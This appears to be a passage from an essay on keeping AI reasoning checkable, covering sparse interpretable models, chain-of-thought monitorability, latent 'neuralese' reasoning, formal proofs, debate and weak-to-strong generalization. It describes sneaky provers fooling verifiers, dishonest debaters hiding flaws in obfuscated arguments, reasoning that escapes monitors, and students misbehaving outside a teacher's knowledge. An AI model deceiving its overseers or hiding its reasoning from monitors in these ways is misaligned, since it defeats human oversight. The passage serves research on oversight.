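OpenAI researchers have tried to make a model's internals readable without choosing the concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

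The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level. What remained is called a circuit. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about equally well.

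The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then carries the type of mark to where the model must close the quotation. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

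In another case, the researchers understood a circuit well enough to predict a mistake. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. Its circuit averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did get long nested lists wrong. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction like this is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible label for a neuron.

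Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Even the low end is five times Yudkowsky's limit and ten times Christiano's. Gao's team sees considerable room for improvement, since many neurons stop doing anything during training and better software could exploit the zeros. But they doubt that such networks will ever come close to the efficiency of dense ones, and consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

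Later work has made sparse models easier to study, but not competitive with dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the extra computing as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

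Using sparse models to explain dense ones would take less compute than replacing the dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on punctuation at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. They suggest using sparse models to cover only a narrow but important area of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception, so that developers could keep using the dense model for everything else.

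These results are for tasks that people can easily describe. Sparsity limits the number of connections but doesn't require the model to use human concepts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A developer could then accept all the drawbacks of sparsity and still get a smaller circuit that nobody understands.

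### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave up to make this text easier to read. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in a set format. The researchers put no other limits on the reasoning because they suspected human patterns of thought would hold the model back. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

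For the next model, R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

If 900 of 1,000 words are English, the reward is 0.9. Suppose a correct answer earns one more point. A correct answer with this mixed reasoning then scores 1.9, while a wrong answer with purely English reasoning scores 1.0, so correctness still matters more. But training compares 16 attempts at each question and favours those that score above the average. When all 16 are correct, the share of English may be the only difference between them, so the model learns mainly to keep to one language.

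DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly reduced performance. In its test on a smaller model with seven billion parameters, the model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on.

The full R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, higher than R1-Zero, but 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1-Zero scored 75.8%. These figures don't isolate the effect of readability, because R1 also learned from thousands of worked examples and went through more stages of training, but they show nothing close to a tenfold slowdown.

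The reward also buys rather little. It counts words, and a passage made up entirely of English words can be impossible to follow.

### Illegible text and checkable solutions

Researchers found in 2025 that some reasoning models write partly illegible text that still helps them reach the right answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues mention examples with odd grammar and strange tokens. They explain that training might produce such text because limits on the length of the reasoning reward a model for compressing it, and ordinary language isn't the most compact way to record a thought. If the strange text helps the model reason, a developer who trains it away may lose some performance.

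In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to make their solutions easier to check. "Provers" wrote solutions, and a small "verifier" predicted whether each one was correct. The training rewarded helpful provers for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and sneaky provers for wrong ones that it accepted. As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people with limited time became better at judging its solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Being easy to follow therefore isn't a reliable sign that a solution is correct.

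Training a model to produce solutions that are easy to check can also leave it less accurate than training it only for correct answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes this loss partly to training one model to be both correct and easy to check. It therefore leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. This made the solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, though the improvement in legibility was judged qualitatively and has not yet been tested with people.

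The developer then pays only for training and running the translator. But the readable text is an account of the solution, not the solver's own reasoning. It may be enough to check the answer, but not to learn what the solver considered along the way.

### What monitorable reasoning costs

OpenAI's more recent work measures something narrower than legibility. Guan and colleagues call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict a particular property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. They score this by multiplying two rates:

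monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating attempts and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

In 13 evaluations, monitors that saw only the model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors can still miss things because the text is unclear. In one example, a model apparently used the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result, but its text was confusing and never named the theorem.

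That example comes from a test in which experts listed every known way to solve certain problems in mathematics and physics. A correct answer counted as monitorable only if the monitor found one of those methods in the model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to use alien or novel concepts, so they set that possibility aside. If a model invented a method and described it clearly, the test would classify its reasoning as unmonitorable, just as if the model had used a known method and left it out of its reasoning.

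To find out what developers give up for monitorability, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it takes more total compute to run. OpenAI calls both the extra compute and the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax".

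Suppose the large model uses 1,000 tokens per answer, and a model a quarter of its size needs 6,000 to do about as well. If computing per token is proportional to size, the smaller model uses 1,500 units of computing per answer (6,000 × 1/4), compared with 1,000 for the large one. An extra 50% is well within both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's standards. Users would probably wait longer, though, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and measured ability on mathematics, science and coding tasks similar to those in training.

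### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

All of this assumes that models reason in words at all. An ordinary language model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and takes that token as its next input. Reasoning in vectors, also called latent reasoning, leaves out the choice. In the designs that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines, the model's final activations hₜ go straight back in as the next input:

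next input = g(hₜ),

where g either leaves the activations unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to words and writes its answer. A method called COCONUT trains a model to do this by gradually replacing stretches of written reasoning with vectors. Another, CODI, has a model learn from its own written reasoning to do the same work in vectors. Other methods don't produce the vectors one at a time, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a kind that refines the whole set together.

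Reasoning in vectors is attractive mainly because a vector can hold much more than a word. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats written reasoning as a narrow channel that loses information. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each choice of token carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers could carry 4,096 bits, about 240 times as much, even if each number held only one bit. An ordinary model keeps some of the other information, because later steps can also use earlier activations. But a result from the final layer can get back to the first layer only through the chosen token.

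A vector might also represent several possibilities at once, such as different paths through a maze, whereas someone reasoning in words has to follow one path at a time. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) is more positive and describes work in which such parallel reasoning can do far more than step-by-step reasoning. Another survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), claims that models can compress written reasoning into much smaller internal states without making it less useful for solving problems.

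These claims describe what vectors can do in favourable conditions, and written reasoning still has a large practical advantage. Developers have improved it mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. *SLPO* (2026) explains that this is hard to do with vectors. When a model picks a word, the word has a probability that training can raise or lower, but a vector passed from one step to the next has none. Researchers have found ways round this for particular designs. *SLPO* proposes a substitute for the missing probabilities that is meant to work for plain vector reasoners, and says such training was previously unexplored for them. Researchers are also still trying to overcome the difference in performance, as in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026).

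How a model's vectors are trained can affect whether it develops alien concepts, as well as how well it performs. According to *SLPO*, most existing methods learn their vectors from written solutions, so the vectors begin as compressed versions of steps that people could follow. Reinforcement learning on final answers would remove that connection, and a model could then develop whatever intermediate ideas worked best without ever having to put them into words.

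Guan and colleagues use "neuralese" for the reasoning of models that no longer think in words. They suggest that overseeing such models would be roughly as effective as monitoring only a model's actions, which worked poorly in their evaluations.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

OpenAI's remedy is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that makes up the difference by reasoning for longer. This may not be possible for the hardest tasks. If the largest model is already reasoning at full length on a problem that only it can solve, no smaller model can replace it. Larger models also do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

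More reinforcement learning might also make a model's reasoning less readable. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at first and then mostly stayed level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. They concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale didn't harm monitorability much, but stressed that they had only two examples. OpenAI has since found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its predecessors.

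Some of the damage seems to be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less informative and gave them extra training to strengthen the connection between their reasoning and their output. The models regained most or all of the monitorability they had lost. The same training also improved models that had not lost any. If this works on frontier models, developers could add a stage of training instead of using a weaker model.

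Gao and colleagues found that a larger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. But they couldn't preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. None of this work answers Christiano's question of whether the overhead grows as fast as the resources the system itself needs.

The performance lost by keeping a model readable could also grow without any change in the readable models, because it depends on how good the best alternative is. At present, developers give up little by having models reason in words, since reasoning in vectors has not yet proved better for general use. If someone worked out how to train models that reason in vectors as effectively as those that reason in words, readable models could suddenly be far behind.

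### Whether rivals could agree to pay

Rival developers are more likely to agree to a restriction if it requires only a small sacrifice. They would currently lose little by agreeing to keep their models' reasoning in words. Agreeing to use only weight-sparse models would reduce every developer's computing efficiency by at least 99%, and anyone who broke the agreement would gain an enormous advantage.

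OpenAI has moved towards a shared standard for written reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company aims to avoid strong, direct optimization pressure on its models' reasoning. It also promises to report monitorability in the documentation for future frontier reasoning models, as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It added results for several older models and published most of its evaluation data so that other developers could report the same measure. In 2025, OpenAI said that developers might need to accept a monitorability tax to deploy more capable models safely.

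These are one company's stated practices, and they don't bind its rivals. Developers also differ on how to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the style of its reasoning, and judged the reasoning as well as the final answer when training the model to be harmless. Guan and colleagues avoid direct pressure on style or content during reinforcement learning because they want the reasoning to remain informative. A joint rule requiring text to look readable could conflict with one meant to preserve what the text reveals, so developers would have to decide which they wanted.

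Developers would also need some way to check on each other. When Guan and colleagues compared models from different companies, they could include only those whose full reasoning was visible, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. They had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series because outsiders could see only summaries of those models' reasoning. An outside inspector would need the full text to confirm a developer's monitorability score. A ban on reasoning in vectors would be easier to verify, because an inspector could check a model's code to see whether its activations are fed back in as input, without judging how well anyone understands the text.

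## Whether conclusions can be checked without sharing the concepts behind them

A developer can also let a model use whatever concepts work best and check only its conclusions, as people already do with the retina network. Whether this works for other tasks depends on how their conclusions can be checked.

| Way of checking | What it needs | What people still have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A claim in exact logical terms | The claim, but not the proof |
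| Experiment | A result that arrives in time to be useful | The measurement |
| Argument | A dispute that narrows to points a judge can settle | Those points |
| Generalisation | Similar cases with known answers | Whether the new cases really are similar |

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof builds every definition and step from a few axioms, so checking it doesn't require understanding what an idea means or why anyone would have it. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms.

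Lean is well suited to checking proofs that use alien concepts. If a model invents a strange kind of object while proving a theorem, it has to define the object exactly before Lean will accept a step that uses it. Mathematicians may not know why the object is useful, but they can look up its definition, which nobody can do for the retina network's features. They can also rely on the theorem before they understand the proof.

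However, the checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, in Lean's arithmetic for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose someone writes "the city's budget balances" as

income − spending = 0.

If a city has an income of 3 and spending of 5, Lean can accept a proof that its budget balances. This happens when the amounts are natural numbers and "balances" is defined as income minus spending equals zero, because Lean's natural-number subtraction returns 0 when the result would be negative. Every step of the proof is correct, even though the city spends more than it takes in.

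### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

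Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might be wrong. It had set a higher standard two months earlier, when it released ten results with a Lean proof for each, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes.

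OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and a construction the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that figure is weak evidence of the true error rate because outside experts had barely started reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

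Checking the rest by hand will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant to him. One of those seven had a Lean proof. If one expert spent two weeks on each of the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof, the work would take about 16 years. Some would take far longer. The mathematician Melissa Lee says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that reviewers can need years for a long technical paper. One of her colleagues found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

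Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". This is limited evidence that the result is wrong, since a weaker model may reject an argument only because it can't follow it.

Bad writing is not evidence of alien concepts, and there is some evidence that AI systems still use human ones in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*, researchers have since verified the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures people had created. That is one mathematician's judgment of one proof, but it fits the view that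 people and strong models can reach the same results with shared concepts.

In the same report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work by removing some technical difficulties. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that it was correct. Mathematicians who rely on a result like this are trusting an argument that they can neither follow nor check. A Lean proof would let them build on it safely before they understood it.

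### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. The Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the written proof.

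The result may well hold despite this. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true will find a different argument from the one the computer checked.

There can be a larger gap between a formal theorem and the question people wanted answered. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month, then released it with assessments. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments of the main claim mostly concern whether the Lean version matches the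 claims in words. He disputes that the material solves half of the official prize problem. OpenAI also described part of it as completing the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. Woit is a harsh critic and had only looked through the material. Still, resolving an objection like this takes someone who knows physics, because a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem is about the right thing.

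### Testing conclusions by experiment

When a conclusion can't be stated formally, people can sometimes test it in practice. For example, a laboratory can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape by measuring the actual shape, however strange the program's reasoning may be.

People can check a conclusion by experiment only if they can measure the results and collect enough of them. Suppose a model designs a dam and claims it will fail less than once in 1,000 years. If the true rate were exactly once in 1,000 years, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 dam-years would be about 5%. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, people would have to build 100 such dams without knowing whether the claim was true, then watch them for 30 years without seeing a failure. Engineers avoid this by testing the concrete and the gates separately, but that works only because they understand how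 the parts combine. If the design works for reasons they don't understand, tests of its parts are weaker evidence about the whole.

### Debate

People may still be able to judge arguments about claims that are too vague to prove and too slow to test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two copies of a model to argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with each copy rewarded for winning. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

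The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because a debate follows only one line of a large argument. Looking four moves ahead in Go means considering almost four billion positions. In a debate, if one debater claims that a move is good, the other chooses the reply it thinks refutes the claim, and they continue in turn, so the judge sees only four moves and one final position. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions through debate than by reading a single written argument.

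The main appeal of debate for alien concepts is that it could let people check an argument without reading all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes an argument that an AI can judge from the same argument in a form that people can judge, which may be far too long to write out. Suppose each step in the model's own terms breaks into ten simpler ones, and each of those into ten more, for 12 rounds until a person can assess the steps. The full version has a trillion steps, but a debate examines only one branch, with a single step at each of the 12 levels. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes the goal as ensuring that every answer people rely on ultimately rests on something a person fully understood.

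The debaters therefore have to find the branch that contains the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens if conclusions can't be checked without sharing the concepts behind them. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater may be certain that the argument has a flaw but unable to identify it.

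Suppose, for example, that the dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If 8,051 weren't prime, it would have a factor from 2 up to its square root, which is just under 90. So the debater makes 11 smaller claims: no number from 2 to 9 divides 8,051, no number from 10 to 17 does, and so on up to 82 to 89. The first ten claims are true, but the last is false because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

The honest debater can learn that the conclusion is false without finding the factor 83. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves a remainder of 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime.

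Trying every possible factor would be easy here. If the number instead has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, a computer can still do the remainder test in moments, but no known method would find a factor on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can split the search into 1,000 ranges without knowing which contains the factor. The honest debater has one chance in 1,000 of challenging the right range, and then has to guess again inside it.

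The judge could side with whoever says "there is a mistake somewhere", but then honest arguments would lose too, since the argument for a real prime looks exactly the same as the argument for a number that isn't prime. Here the honest debater could explain the remainder test. But if it used an alien concept to work out that the conclusion is false, it may be unable to convince the judge, who can't follow the real reason, and it can't find a flaw that the judge would recognise.

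### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out a newer protocol that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it challenges as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

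Suppose one of 1,000 smaller claims is false, and an estimator that can't tell which gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates imply that one claim is false on average, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without locating the mistake. To win, the prover has to name an estimate that is badly wrong. The estimates are off by 0.1 percentage points for the 999 true claims and 99.9 points for the false one, but the prover doesn't know which claim that is either. If the prover tries the same trick in the next round, the estimator's error is at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims at each level, or one in a million here.

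The researchers prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the estimates can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is unstable. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is only 37%, so an estimator can cast doubt on a correct chain by being very slightly unsure of each step. A conclusion that rests on a majority of 1,000 independent pieces of evidence is stable, because lowering each estimate by 0.1 percentage points barely changes the conclusion's probability.

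The title therefore overstates the result. The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but honest arguments that depend on long chains may lose too. Mathematics has many such chains, though a proof checker can often verify them. The theorem is more promising for intuitions that combine many weak signals, as the retina network may do. Even then, people have to judge the smallest claims correctly, and training has to produce debaters that argue well.

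### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested a simpler kind of debate, in which models argued over questions about stories that the judges couldn't read but the debaters could quote. Weaker models judging these debates chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any debate. Human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any debate.

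Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Weaker judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But they did clearly better with a debate than on their own only when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't.

These experiments are encouraging about judges who lack information, but lacking a concept is a different problem. A judge can understand a passage from a story once a debater quotes it. The results also depend on how much less capable the judge is than the debaters. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated success rates for overseers whose general ability was 400 Elo points below that of the system they oversaw. The estimated rate was about 52% in a debate game, but only about 10% in a game where the overseer had to spot a backdoor planted in code. Nobody seems to have tested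 debate on questions where the debaters demonstrably use a concept that the judge lacks.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

If people can't follow even an argument, they can train a model on cases they can judge and hope it behaves well on the others. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by letting a weak model stand in for the person. They trained a small model, used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. They measured how much of the difference the student recovered:

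performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and that model.

Students regularly outperformed their teachers. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 to do language tasks, ordinary training typically recovered about a quarter of the gap, and a method that reinforced the student's own confident answers recovered nearly 80%. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% when the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

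GPT-4 has long since been overtaken, but the theory that followed explains when such training should work. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher,

with each quantity measured as an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 0.09 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.04. The student improves by failing to copy the teacher's mistakes.

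The main condition is that the truth is among the simple rules the student can express in its own representation. An ontology mismatch could break this condition. Improvement is also not guaranteed if the teacher's mistaken judgments are among those rules, because the student can then copy them exactly and have zero disagreement with the teacher. Such a student is the human simulator from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, in a different setting. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4, and that their student models had already seen many human answers to such tasks during earlier training.

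Later experiments give more reason for caution. Wenkai Yang and colleagues (2024) gave strong student models a second objective that conflicted with the teacher's. The students could behave well in cases within the teacher's knowledge and badly in cases outside it, and this got worse as the gap in ability grew. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that students gain most from teachers whose knowledge differs from their own, but that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. An AI system that replaces the human teacher may therefore share the student's blind spots.

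### What stays out of reach

None of these checks can settle a question such as "Will this plan leave people in a good position in 30 years?" Nobody can write the question as a theorem without first deciding what a good position is. An experiment would take 30 years and could be run only once. Debaters can break the question into smaller ones, but some of those may depend on intuitions that no judge can assess. Training on easier cases requires similar plans whose results people can evaluate, but there are few such plans, and most come from a world without advanced AI. The answer is inaccessible information in Christiano's sense, and a model's alien concepts may be most valuable for questions of this kind.

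Much useful work can still be checked. A safe system could use any concepts to prove theorems, write programs that meet a formal specification, propose molecules for a laboratory to measure, or forecast next month's electricity demand. Even large plans have many checkable parts. For the city's transit system, engineers can verify the loads on a bridge, simulate the timetable and compare passenger numbers with the forecast after a year, but they can't verify how the city will grow around the lines over the following decades.

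Nobody has measured how much valuable work can be checked without sharing the concepts behind it. Most tasks probably can be, at least in part, though slow checks would still put a safe system behind a rival that skips them. The share could be quite different if work is weighted by its consequences, because a few decisions about whom to trust, what to build and which risks to take may determine who has influence later. The strategy-stealing argument is about those decisions.
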